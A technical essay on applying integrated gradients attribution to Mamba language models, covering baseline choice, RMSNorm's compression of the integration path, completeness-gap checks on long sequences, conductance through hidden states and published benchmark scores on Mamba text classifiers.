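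IDG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i · dF/dα dα

They also place more sample points where the output changes quickly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three ResNet-type networks, their method beat IG, Left IG and two curved-path methods on all twelve combinations of network and metric. For ResNet-101, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.181 with IG to 0.108 with theirs.

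Walker and colleagues' method doesn't satisfy completeness even when the output never decreases along the path, the case for which they claim it. By the chain rule, the attributions sum to the integral of (dF/dα)², so for F(x) = x between 0 and 0.5 the total is 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the one-gate example, the sum is +2.0 while the true change is −0.995, so even the sign is wrong. Pixel rankings, which are what the tests measured, can still be good under these conditions. Losing the sign is more serious for a decay gate, where it distinguishes erasing from keeping. With two gates, the extra weight on the steep part of the path also raises the share attributed to the gate that ends at 30 to nearly 99%.

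### Newer remedies, and whether they reach recurrences

Recent papers disagree about which part of the path to trust. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, bend the path around the high-gradient regions that Walker and colleagues emphasize. On a simple two-dimensional classification task, Salek and Enguehard found that straight-line IG gave very different scores to points on the same plateau, where the model's output was nearly constant. Similarly, in the two-gate example, moving a gate along a plateau from 6 to 30 changes its share from 50% to 98%.

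They propose a stricter condition than completeness, that the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in output. The hundred-step erasing case fails this condition because its absolute attributions add up to about 1,800 times the output. A path that first raises the decay and then writes the value would satisfy it, and would give the first token all of the tiny output. But the condition doesn't determine how to divide credit for redundant erasure. Closing the two gates in either order or together satisfies it, but the attributions are entirely different in each case. Some functions also can't satisfy the condition on any path. For F = x_1 − x_2, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives the attributions 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1.

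Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line but change how they divide each small step in the output among the features. Each feature gets a share proportional to exp(g²/τ), where g is its gradient and τ is a temperature, so the shares are nearly equal wherever all the gradients are small. Across eleven image models, this method was about 47 times more stable under small changes to the input than the next-best method, but it improved scores on faithfulness tests by only 0.44% on average. With the temperature of 3 that worked well for those models, each of the two gates would get about half the credit. If there were a third input with no effect on the output, however, it would get a third of the credit. A lower temperature would reduce this problem.

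Other proposals change the order or the weighting of the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces the broad structure of an image before its details. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over many baselines along the line and shows that this is equivalent to giving more weight to gradients near the input. This weighting is the opposite of Left IG's, and with evenly spread baselines it would halve the single gate's score to −0.50. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that path methods reduce saturation but that the result still depends on the baseline and the path.

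Almost all the evidence for these remedies comes from image classifiers without a recurrence. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which studies forecasts of Singapore's economic growth, applies IG to a gated recurrent network, but it uses the ordinary straight-line path.

The rule that Kakati and Puhan use in VMamba is the closest thing to a saturation remedy that has been tested on a selective recurrence. For softplus and the exponential, they replace the gradient with the total change in output divided by the total change in input, so a single gate gets its full attribution of −0.995 even if the function is flat at the endpoint. Their midpoint rule for the product of a decay factor and the state gives two redundant gates about half the attribution each, even if one of them ends at 30.

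This equal split depends on how the program computes the product. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such finite differences because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Here, a program could produce the same output by adding the two step sizes first and taking one exponential of the sum. The same rule would divide the credit in proportion to the changes in step size, 6 and 30, and give the gates 17% and 83%. IG gives them 2% and 98% for both programs.

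## The zero embedding as baseline in a Mamba language model

In the worked examples, the baseline's step sizes were free choices. In a Mamba language model, they are determined by the baseline embedding, which is usually recommended to be a vector of zeros at every position. The account below of the straight path from those zeros to a real sentence is derived from the formulas of the Mamba block rather than from measurements on a trained model.

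### The network at zero

The block first normalises each token's embedding, which leaves a zero embedding at zero. The projection that follows has no offset, so the convolution also receives zeros. The convolution usually has an offset. The default configuration in EasyDeL, a software library that includes Mamba, switches it on and leaves the offsets of the block's main projections off. After the convolution and the SiLU, each channel therefore holds one constant value across all positions. The layer computes B_t, C_t and part of the step size from these constants. The step-size projection then adds its own offset, as shown in a port of the block on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

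If the convolution's contribution is small, the step size at the zero embedding is the softplus of that last offset. Gu and Dao initialize the offset so that the step size is uniformly distributed between 0.001 and 0.1. Over a hundred tokens, the cumulative decay in a coordinate with A = −1 then lies between 0.1 and 10. The baselines S0 = 1 and S0 = 10 of the hundred-step example both fall within this range, so a single zero embedding can produce the erasing case in one channel and the keeping case in another. For A = −1, the median channel retains 0.6% of an early value, and about 6% of channels retain more than half. In the fastest of the 16 coordinates, with A = −16, no channel retains more than 20%. Training changes the offsets, so for a trained model one has to read them from the weights.

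The state at this baseline is nonzero, because the constants add to it at every step, but it doesn't affect the output. The scan's output is multiplied by a gate, which is zero because it is the SiLU of a projection of zeros. Each block therefore adds nothing to the zero embedding and passes zeros to the next block. If the output layer has no offset either, every logit is exactly zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline has a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline score. The zero embedding meets this condition for logits, so a logit's attributions sum to the logit. A log-probability's attributions don't sum to the log-probability, because at the baseline all 50,280 vocabulary entries have equal logits and therefore a log-probability of −10.8 each.

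### How RMSNorm compresses the path

The normalisation in Mamba language models is usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

norm(x) = w · x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here w is a learned weight for each coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. One model derived from the 130-million-parameter Mamba sets ε to 0.00001 in its Hugging Face configuration file.

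Take an embedding of root-mean-square size r. On the straight path from zero, its direction never changes. Its size before normalisation is αr, and after normalisation (leaving out w) it is

ρ(α) = αr / √(α²r² + ε)

As soon as αr is well above √ε, which is about 0.003, this is close to 1 and hardly grows any more.

| Fraction of the path | Normalised size, r = 0.1 | Normalised size, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
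| 0.001 | 3% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 99.95% |
| 1 | 99.95% | 100% |

All the quantities the first block computes, including the values, the step sizes, B_t, C_t and the multiplicative gate, depend on the normalised vectors. Almost all of the change in these quantities occurs in the first tenth of the path when the embeddings have size 0.1, and in the first hundredth when they have size 1.

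The IG integral depends on the route through input space, not on how fast α covers it. If the model had only one block and no residual connection, and all embeddings had the same size, the normalised vectors would move in a straight line from zero to their real values, and the scores would equal those of ordinary IG on the normalised vectors.

This equivalence fails when embeddings differ in size. Suppose one token's embedding has size 1 and another's has size 0.1. When the first has reached half its normalised size along the path, the second has reached only 6%, so the token with the larger embedding changes its gates first. At the real input, both have practically the same normalised size, so the difference in embedding size doesn't affect the first block's gates there. In the example of two gates that erase the same value, the gate that closed first received nearly all the credit. Here,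 embedding size could determine which gate closes first.

RMSNorm also weakens the argument that zero is a good baseline because unimportant words have short embedding vectors. A word with an embedding of size 0.01 still enters the first block at 95% of full strength. Its short vector reduces its influence only through the residual connection, which bypasses the block.

The zero baseline also makes the integral harder to approximate numerically. A sum over 50 evenly spaced points takes its first gradient at α = 0.02. For a function that is linear in the normalised vector, this sum recovers about 68% of the true change if r = 0.1, and about 3% if r = 1. Placing many of the points close to α = 0 fixes this.

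Gradient × Input does worse because it uses only the gradient at the real input, where scaling an embedding barely changes the normalised vector. For the same linear function with r = 0.1, the scores of a token's coordinates sum to about 0.1% of the output, though individual scores may still be large and cancel.

### What changes on the rest of the path

After this early stretch, the first block's output is nearly constant, but the embedding itself keeps growing on the residual connection. The second block normalises the sum

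αx + o

where x is the embedding and o is the first block's output. Suppose that o has the same size as the full embedding and is perpendicular to it. At α = 0.1, the embedding then accounts for 1% of the squared length of the sum. At α = 0.5 it accounts for 20%, and at the real input for 50%. Later blocks therefore do change along the whole path, in response to a growing proportion of raw embedding in their input.

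Along most of the path from the zero embedding to the input, the words already act on the first block at full strength, while the residual connection carries them at reduced strength. No real text produces this combination.

To check how much of the attribution comes from each stretch, one can run the model on embeddings shrunk to a tenth of their size. By completeness, the attributions from the first tenth of the path sum to the output at that point minus the output at zero, and those from the rest sum to the remaining change. If the output is already near its final value at α = 0.1, the net change comes almost entirely from gates moving away from the settings their offsets gave them. The later stretch can still add large scores that cancel each other, as Miglani and colleagues found for image classifiers.

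### Other baselines

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline compares the network's output on the sentence with its output when only its offsets contribute. Few people who want an explanation have that comparison in mind, and other baselines suit other questions.

One candidate baseline is a special token, such as the padding or end-of-text token. The Hugging Face configuration gives these two tokens the same ID, so in that model they produce the same baseline vector. An end-of-text token typically marks a boundary between documents, where a selective model can clear its state. A baseline made of these tokens may therefore have very large step sizes, and the attributions would measure the text's effect relative to a row of document breaks. Such a row is an odd input, so the gates might not behave as they do at a single break. The path from this baseline doesn't start at zero, which removes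 the compression by RMSNorm. Between two perpendicular vectors of equal size, the direction turns by only 7% of the total angle in the first tenth of the path.

Masked language models such as BERT have a "mask" token trained to stand in for any word. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues that this token is a better baseline than the padding token, whose untrained vector could lie close to some meaningful word. The paper measures comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. For plain IG on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, comprehensiveness on the SST2 film-review sentences was 0.445 with the mask baseline and 0.251 with padding. But the test itself seems to have changed with the baseline, because the results for Gradient × Input, which has no baseline, also differ between the two sets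 of tables. Part of the improvement may therefore come from what replaced the removed words. Enguehard also notes that GPT-2 has no mask token, and a Mamba model trained to predict the next token doesn't need one.

The mean of all embeddings seems a neutral baseline, against which attributions measure what each word adds beyond an average word. Its effect on the gates depends on whether the embeddings share a common component. If the 50,280 vectors of a vocabulary had size 0.1 and pointed in independent random directions, their mean would have size 0.0004. RMSNorm would bring it to only 14% of full size, so this baseline would resemble zero. If the vectors also shared a common component of size 0.01, RMSNorm would enlarge that component to 95% of full size, and the gates would respond to it as they do to a real token. The gates at the mean embedding also differ from the mean of the gates,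 because softplus and SiLU are nonlinear.

Using another real text of the same length as the baseline gives gates that the model actually uses. The scores then explain why the model's output differs between the two texts, which is often what people want to know. They depend heavily on how the texts line up, because a token that is identical in both gets a score of exactly zero. Suppose both texts begin with the same word, and the later tokens keep its value in the real text (S1 = 1) but erase it in the baseline (S0 = 10). The first token gets a score of zero, and the later tokens get the whole difference of 0.368v. This is a sensible result, but the zero does not mean that the first word is irrelevant.

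Averaging the scores over several baselines compares the text with a typical alternative. The averaged scores sum to the output minus the baselines' average output. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters in the hundred-step example. At the real input, the later tokens have steps of 0.01, so the output is 0.368v. In every baseline, the first token writes nothing to the state. The scores are in units of v, and the step sizes are illustrative.

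| Baseline | Baseline step per later token | First token | Later tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding, channel in the middle of the initial range | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.278 |
| Tokens that clear the state | 3 | 0.0012 | 0.367 |
| Other text with the same step sizes | 0.01 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Average of the three scores | – | 0.153 | 0.215 |

The first token's share of the same output ranges from 0.3% to 100%. Averaging the scores also differs from using one averaged baseline. A single baseline with the mean step of 1.02 would give the first token a score of 0.0036v, about a fortieth of the averaged score. The baseline that retains the most has the greatest weight in the averaged score.

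Sundararajan and colleagues used a mixed baseline for their translation network, with zeros for all tokens except the start and end markers. The markers then get no score, so only the words between them do.Mamba's baseline could keep a prompt's fixed instructions in the same way, although the instructions' step sizes would still affect the other tokens' scores.

### Moving through words instead of between them

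In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) keep the endpoints but replace the straight line between them, because most points on that line lie far from any real word and the model's gradients there may be meaningless. Their method, Discretized IG, selects one of the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, adjusts the neighbour's coordinates so that each one lies between the current word and the baseline, and repeats the search from there. If the integrals along this path are computed exactly, their sum still satisfies completeness.

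With a padding baseline, this method beat IG and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of language model and review data set. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred its explanations to IG's. But when Enguehard switched to the mask baseline, plain IG beat Discretized IG on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. The choice of baseline apparently mattered more than keeping the intermediate points close to words.

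In Mamba, choosing intermediate points near real words would keep the normalised vectors at roughly full size and the gates plausible for much of the path, but not all the way to a zero baseline. Every continuous path to zero must cross the small region where ε matters, and there the first block's gates all return to their offsets. Adding more of these points doesn't necessarily help, because it lengthens the path in Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren found that the completeness error grew as they added such points, but fell from 4.9% to 1.9% when they repeatedly inserted midpoints between the existing ones.

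### Moving one token at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, addresses a different fault. On the ordinary path all words fade together, so the context of each word fades as well. Sequential IG moves only one word from the baseline to its real embedding, leaves every other word in place, and repeats this for each word in turn. For word i, the baseline is the real sentence with only that word replaced, written x̄^i. Completeness then holds separately for each word:

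sum of word i's scores = F(x) − F(x̄^i)

The right-hand side is the change in output from replacing a single word, a much older idea known as occlusion. The sum does not depend on the path between the two endpoints. Enguehard then divides all scores by a common norm, which leaves their order unchanged. To rank words, Sequential IG therefore uses many gradients to approximate what one extra forward pass per word computes exactly. Occlusion would save a lot of computation, since Sequential IG took about five days for BERT on 2,000 long film reviews with one graphics processor. The gradients remain useful only for dividing a word's score among its coordinates. Computing the word totals exactly also avoids the compression by RMSNorm.

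In Enguehard's experiments with the mask baseline, Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations. On BERT and SST2, for example, Sequential IG scored 0.392 and IG scored 0.345. The test removes words from an otherwise real sentence, so it favours a method that measures the effect of doing this. The result is still relevant to anyone who wants to predict that effect.

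The hundred-step example shows what this gains and loses in a recurrence. In the erasing case, moving only the first token gives it

v · exp(−10) = 0.000045v

because the real later tokens erase its value throughout. Returning one later token's step from 0.1 to the baseline's 0.01 lowers the total decay from 10 to 9.91, so its score is

v · exp(−10) − v · exp(−9.91) = −0.0000043v

All hundred together get −0.00043v. The large opposing scores that IG gave, 0.0409v and −0.0408v, have disappeared. The remaining scores accurately describe the effect of small changes to the real input, but they add up to −0.00038v while the output rises by 0.000045v from the baseline, so completeness across tokens is lost. In the keeping case, the first token gets 0.368v and the later ones get 3.17v, which together are almost ten times the output. Enguehard reports a similar mismatch for BERT on SST2, where the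 scores missed the true difference by 4.82 with Sequential IG and by 0.304 with IG.

When two gates each erase the same value, Sequential IG gives each a score of only −0.0025, although together they change the output by −0.995. When both gates must stay open to keep the value, each gets +0.993. The size of the score distinguishes these cases in Sequential IG but not in IG. However, Sequential IG attributes almost none of the effect to redundant erasures, which may well be common in a long text with many erasing tokens.

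Completeness holds again if the tokens switch one at a time and stay switched, but the attributions then depend on the order. In the erasing case, switching the first token first gives it 0.368v and the later ones −0.368v. Switching it last gives it 0.000045v and the later ones nothing. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares plain, Sequential and Discretized IG for word-level explanations. For a recurrence, these methods clearly differ in more than precision.

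### The path of least resistance

Salek and Enguehard's method, Geodesic IG, steers around high gradients. It moves all tokens together and measures a path's length by the total change in output along it, counting both rises and falls. In the erasing case, the output rises and falls again along the straight path, which has a length of about 0.030v, compared with 0.000045v for a path that never overshoots.

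To find such a path in a large network, Salek and Enguehard start from the straight line and adjust it by optimisation. They report that the ends of the path can drift towards points with lower gradients, and they add a penalty against this. In a model with RMSNorm, even a slight drift from a zero baseline would matter, because an endpoint of size 0.01 instead of 0 would put the normalised vector at 95% of full size at the start of the path. The integration would then miss almost all of the first block's change.

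Salek and Enguehard tested the method on synthetic data and photographs, but not on language. On 100 photographs, it took about 14 minutes per picture, roughly 840 times as long as IG, and raised the area under the comprehensiveness curve from 0.21 to 0.27. For a Mamba language model, checking the gate values at a few candidate baselines takes far less compute and shows directly whether each baseline erases or keeps information from the early tokens.

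## What adds up: a completeness check on a long sequence

For any baseline and path, a gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output is numerical error. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) calls this gap the convergence delta and uses it to choose the number of path steps for several language models. About 500 steps were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but the paper used 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

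A small gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the gap but remain in the scores. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove that the gap equals the error in numerically integrating dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the path. They conclude that the gap is a good stand-in for integration error. This holds for the total, but dF/dα is a sum with one term for each input coordinate, and each term has its own error. In a long recurrence these errors can cancel almost perfectly, because the early token's positive score and the later tokens' negative scores depend on the same retention factor.

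### Three thousand tokens and thirty steps

The following original calculation extends the hundred-step example. The first token again writes αv at a fraction α of the path, and 3,000 later tokens follow. Their steps are 0.1 each at the real input and zero at the baseline, so S0 = 0 and S1 = 300. The output along the path is

F(α) = αv · exp(−300α)

It is zero at the baseline and about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ v at the real input. The exact scores are 0.0033v for the first token and −0.0033v for the later tokens together.

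Now replace the integral with thirty evenly spaced points, taking the gradient at the right end of each interval, as in the formula from Sundararajan and colleagues. The first point is α = 1/30, where the retention factor has already dropped to exp(−10). The first token gets

v · (1/30) · (exp(−10) + exp(−20) + …) = 0.0000015v

This is about 2,200 times too small. The later tokens get −0.000015v, also far too small in magnitude. But the two scores add up to −0.000014v, and the true difference in output is practically zero, so the gap is only 0.000014v. The error in each score is about 245 times as large as that gap.

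This happens because the output rises and falls before the first of the thirty points. It climbs to 0.0012v at α = 1/300 and is back down to 0.0000015v by α = 1/30. The points cover only a stretch where the output stays close to zero, and the total change from baseline to input is also close to zero.

Taking each gradient at the middle of its interval helps the first token, which now gets 0.00022v, about 15 times too little. But the gap grows to 0.0009v, 66 times what it was with right endpoints. Anyone who chose between the two rules by the size of the gap would choose the worse one. More steps lead to the same confusion (all values in units of v):

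| Steps | First token, right endpoints | Gap | First token, midpoints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0000015 | 0.000014 | 0.00022 | 0.00090 |
| 100 | 0.00052 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.0015 |
| 300 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 | 0.00026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0029 | 0.00045 | 0.0033 | 0.000025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0033 | 0.000050 | 0.0033 | 0.00000025 |

With right endpoints, going from 30 to 300 steps raises the first token's score from 0.05% to 58% of its exact value, but the completeness gap grows about eightyfold. The gap doesn't fall back to its 30-step level until about 37,000 steps.

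A baseline without any decay is only a limiting case. With baseline steps of 0.001, the smallest step size at Mamba's initialization, S0 is 3 and the first token's exact score is 0.00017v. A right-endpoint sum with 30 points still underestimates this score by a factor of about 2,000.

### How a large logit hides the gap

This example alone would fail a relative test, because any gap is enormous next to an output difference of 10⁻¹³¹ v. But in a real network, other channels and tokens also contribute to the logit. Suppose they add 5v to it through a part of the network that is easy to integrate. By linearity, the attributions for that part add to the ones above, and the gap stays the same. It is then 0.0003% of the output difference with right endpoints and 0.02% with midpoints, both well within the 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues mention.

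An error of 0.0033v is harmless for a logit of 5v as a whole, but it matters for a single token. The average score over 3,001 tokens is 0.0017v, so the first token's exact score is twice the average, while its computed score is less than a thousandth of the average. Thirty steps therefore give the wrong answer about whether the early part of a long text received any credit, and the completeness check doesn't reveal this.

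### Checks that catch the error

The most direct remedy is to watch the scores of individual tokens as the number of steps grows. Going from 30 to 60 right endpoints multiplies the first token's score by 75. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, test convergence this way for contributions traced through single chains of hidden units. In a small network for handwritten digits, they used the values at 512 steps as a reference. At 64 steps, the errors in single contributions were at least two orders of magnitude smaller than a typical contribution. Liu and colleagues also checked the total in a vision Transformer. For the class "pill bottle", its gap was 1.8% of the output difference at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For the class "convertible", it was still 1.1% at 512 steps, so a step count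 that is enough for one class may not be enough for another.

The comparison should use the scores, not just their order. In *XU-RS*, a paper on attributing a language model's uncertainty to the words of a prompt, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) warn that stable rankings can hide inaccurate values. The 3,000-token example is an extreme case, in which the first token's score varies by a factor of 2,200 depending on the number of steps, but the token ranks first every time because all the other scores are negative.

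The way the gap changes as steps are added is also informative. For a variant of IG that follows causal relations between features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that the relative gap roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, as theory predicts for a simple sum once the steps are fine enough. In the table, the gap with right endpoints approaches this pattern only beyond 1,000 steps. If the gap grows with more steps, it is a sign that the earlier sum missed part of the path.

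The example gives a test for recurrences that takes less compute. The accuracy of the first token's score depends only on how much the cumulative decay changes between neighbouring points on the path. If it changes by 1, right endpoints recover 58% of the score and midpoints 96%. If it changes by 10, as it does here, they recover almost none of it. The layer computes its step sizes on every forward pass, so one can record them at two neighbouring points and compare the sums. At a fixed change in decay per token, the number of integration steps has to grow with the length of the text, so a setting that worked for a hundred tokens can fail for three thousand.

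Adding steps everywhere is wasteful, since nearly all of the first token's credit comes from the first hundredth of the path. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a sum over left endpoints and places the points so as to minimise it:

error ≲ ½ · Σ_i |g′(α_i)| · (α_(i+1) − α_i)²

Here g is the gradient along the path, and g′ is its rate of change. The bound is large when intervals are wide where the gradient changes quickly. For the first token, g is exp(−300α), and the spacing that minimises the bound is proportional to exp(150α), which doubles every 0.5% of the path. A crude approximation to this spacing puts twenty of the thirty points at the midpoints of equal intervals in the first twentieth of the path and the other ten in the rest. It gives the first token 0.00326v, or 98% of its exact score.

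Packing points near the start helps if the output changes there, which happens when the later tokens erase more at the real input than at the baseline. If they erase less, the output changes mostly near the end. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule with unequal weights, handles both cases because its points crowd towards both ends. Feng and colleagues use it because m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. They build a graph network entirely from polynomial operations, so eight points give exact attributions for a model with four blocks. The rule isn't exact for Mamba, which uses exponentials, but thirty points give the first token 0.00333v in the example, with a gap of 0.000002v. The rule would be less accurate if a gate switched abruptly in the middle of the path.

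### Attributions through hidden units

Even with exact integrals, the guarantee covers only the coordinates of the path, which for a language model are the entries of the token embeddings. People who study recurrent models often want something else, namely how much of the output passes through the state at a given position. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to such questions with a quantity they named conductance. For a hidden unit y, it is

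Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

At each point on the usual straight path, the formula multiplies the change in the hidden unit by that unit's effect on the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues write dy/dα as a sum over the inputs, so the formula also gives how much of a particular word's score passes through a particular unit.

The second factor, dy/dα, matters in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of hidden units) from an image classifier in order of conductance, and across 100 photographs the prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals. When they ranked filters by a score that averages ∂F/∂y and leaves out dy/dα, removing the top ten changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

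The conductances of all the units in one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states the condition for this by writing the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer from the input and G computes the output from the layer alone. As α goes from 0 to 1, the hidden values H trace a curve, and conductance is a path method for G along that curve, so the conductances sum to the change in G between the curve's endpoints. The argument fails if G depends on anything outside the chosen units, and in a recurrent network the state at a single position never contains later words.

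The 3,000-token example makes the failure easy to compute. Take the state after 1,500 of the later tokens. Its conductance includes the first token's whole score and half of the later tokens' total:

0.0033v − 0.0017v = 0.0017v

up to rounding. The output doesn't change, so this is not a complete account. What is missing is the −0.0017v that belongs to the other 1,500 tokens, whose decay acts on the state afterwards. (The state itself is practically zero at both ends of the path. A straight line between those two values would give it no credit at all, while the curve it really follows rises and falls again.)

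Adding the conductances of the states at all positions makes the problem worse. The state at each position contains what remains of the state before it, so the sum counts the first token's contribution again at every position. The conductances of all 3,001 states add up to 5.0v, although the output hardly differs between baseline and input. A map of conductance over time can still show where credit flows, but its entries are not shares of the change in output.

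### A complete cut through a Mamba model

Liu and colleagues treat a feedforward network as a graph and assign a contribution to every route from an input to the output. They prove that the contributions of several parts of the network add up to the output difference if every route belongs to exactly one part. A recurrent model that reads a text of fixed length is also a feedforward graph, with one copy of each layer per position. The state at a single position doesn't meet the theorem's condition because it misses some routes, and the states at all positions together don't meet it because they count many routes more than once.

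One can get a complete set by cutting the model between positions t and t + 1 and collecting everything needed to finish the computation without the first t tokens. For a Mamba model that reads its prediction from the last position, this means each layer's recurrent state after position t, the recent inputs that each layer's convolution will use again, and the embeddings of all tokens after t. These quantities determine the output, so the conductances of the states and convolution inputs, plus the IG scores of the later embeddings, add up to F(x) − F(x′).

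The convolution is easy to forget because it reaches back only a few positions. *Towards Universality* (2024) describes it as a combination of the current input and the three before it, so each layer carries three past inputs across the cut. Experiments suggest that this short reach matters. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters on sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. They found evidence that the convolution in layer 39 shifts the names one position forward before the layer stores them in its state. If the sequence were cut directly after a name, that layer's state would then contain little trace of the name, which would still be in the convolution's inputs. *Towards Universality* used a task in which the model continues a repeated pair of tokens.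 Replacing the inputs to the layer 17 convolution for either token of the first pair significantly changed the output. The convolution had combined both tokens at the position after the pair.

The convolution input at position t affects later positions directly and also helps determine the state at position t. An ordinary gradient with respect to that input includes both effects, so using it to compute these conductances would count the part that runs through the state twice. Avoiding this requires treating the stored inputs as separate copies used only at later positions, and holding the state fixed when differentiating with respect to them.

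Other readouts need a larger collection. If a classifier averages the last layer's outputs over all positions, the collection must also include the outputs up to position t, because they reach the prediction without crossing to position t + 1. If a model scans its input in both directions, information crosses the cut both ways, so the computation can't be finished from one side.

Even a complete cut gives only the net contribution of each unit. Liu and colleagues examined a hidden unit in their digit network that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Its paths to the output carried large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Similarly, a state coordinate with zero conductance may be unused, or its positive and negative contributions through later layers may cancel.

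### Embeddings and words

IG scores from a zero baseline can also add up exactly and still be a poor guide to what would happen without the words. Completeness concerns the difference between two sets of vectors, and it holds even if one set corresponds to no text, which is possible because words are discrete. A zero vector still decays the state, whereas deleting the token removes its decay as well. For a coordinate with A = −1 and a step of 0.001, 3,000 zero vectors preserve 5% of an earlier value. With a step of 0.1, they preserve exp(−300) of it, which is effectively zero. Deleting the 3,000 tokens would preserve all of it in both cases.

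*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a general problem for models trained to predict the next token, because they never learn to treat a zero or padding vector as an absence of information. The model it studies was trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask's embedding can serve as its baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrating its gradient-based token score from a zero baseline made the attributions worse, because part of the path lies far from any real input. Both the original and integrated scores are the paper's own, so this is only modest evidence about IG in general.

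Using real text as the baseline avoids the problem of the zero vector, but the attributions can then sum to the wrong difference. Achara and colleagues use other exam questions as references, cut or pad them to the length of the original prompt, and keep the original's position settings. These changes may alter the model's output on the reference. Achara and colleagues note that the attributions can still account accurately for the altered difference, so they separately measure how much the preparation changed it. Padding can be especially harmful in a recurrent model. If 500 padding tokens with steps of 0.01 follow a short reference, a coordinate with A = −1 retains less than 1% of the reference's contribution at the readout. The scores would still sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the real text and on a reference it had mostly erased.

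## Integrated gradients on Mamba text classifiers

The worked examples show that IG can give strange scores in a selective recurrence, but not whether those scores rank words badly in a trained model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues appear to have run the first benchmark that included IG on Mamba, to test MambaLRP. They wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet applied general gradient-based explanation methods to Mamba.

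### Models, texts and settings

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Medical BIOS contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations, and Emotion contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The fine-tuned models classified between 89% and 94% of the validation texts correctly.

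They ran IG with 30 steps in the attribution library Captum. They don't state the baseline, but Captum defaults to zeros and to the Gauss–Legendre integration rule. If they kept these defaults, RMSNorm's compression of the path caused little numerical error. For a function that is linear in the normalised vector, 30 Gauss–Legendre points recover almost exactly the true change when embeddings have size 0.1, and 107% of it when they have size 1. Thirty evenly spaced points, each at the right end of its interval, would recover 49% and 1%.

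The texts are short. One SST-2 sentence shown in the paper has 18 tokens. With Mamba's initial step sizes, 18 tokens give a cumulative decay of at most 1.8 in a coordinate with A = −1, compared with 10 in the hundred-step example. The benchmark therefore tests IG on selective recurrences but barely tests it on long ones.

### The scores

The table gives the flipping scores that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published. Each row is one model on one dataset, and higher is better.

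| Dataset and model | Random ranking | Gradient × Input | SmoothGrad | IG | Attention Rollout | MambaAttr | LRP with LN-rule | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 130M | −0.012 | 0.078 | 1.377 | 0.857 | 0.657 | 1.190 | 0.877 | 1.978 |
| SST-2, 1.4B | −0.106 | −0.106 | −0.383 | 0.216 | 0.431 | 0.626 | 0.961 | 1.248 |
| SST-2, 2.8B | 0.007 | −0.043 | −0.675 | 0.322 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.820 | 1.157 |
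| Medical BIOS, 130M | 0.044 | 0.200 | 1.661 | 1.296 | 2.228 | 3.126 | 2.217 | 3.906 |
| Medical BIOS, 1.4B | −0.014 | −0.634 | −2.300 | 1.065 | 1.076 | 3.006 | 3.456 | 4.234 |
| Medical BIOS, 2.8B | −0.037 | −1.434 | −1.908 | 1.937 | 2.241 | 5.326 | 5.305 | 7.083 |
| SNLI, 130M | 0.010 | −0.039 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.242 | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.989 |
| SNLI, 1.4B | 0.002 | −0.039 | −0.687 | 0.218 | 0.371 | 0.554 | 0.656 | 0.897 |
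| SNLI, 2.8B | 0.000 | 0.083 | −0.747 | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.731 | 0.899 |
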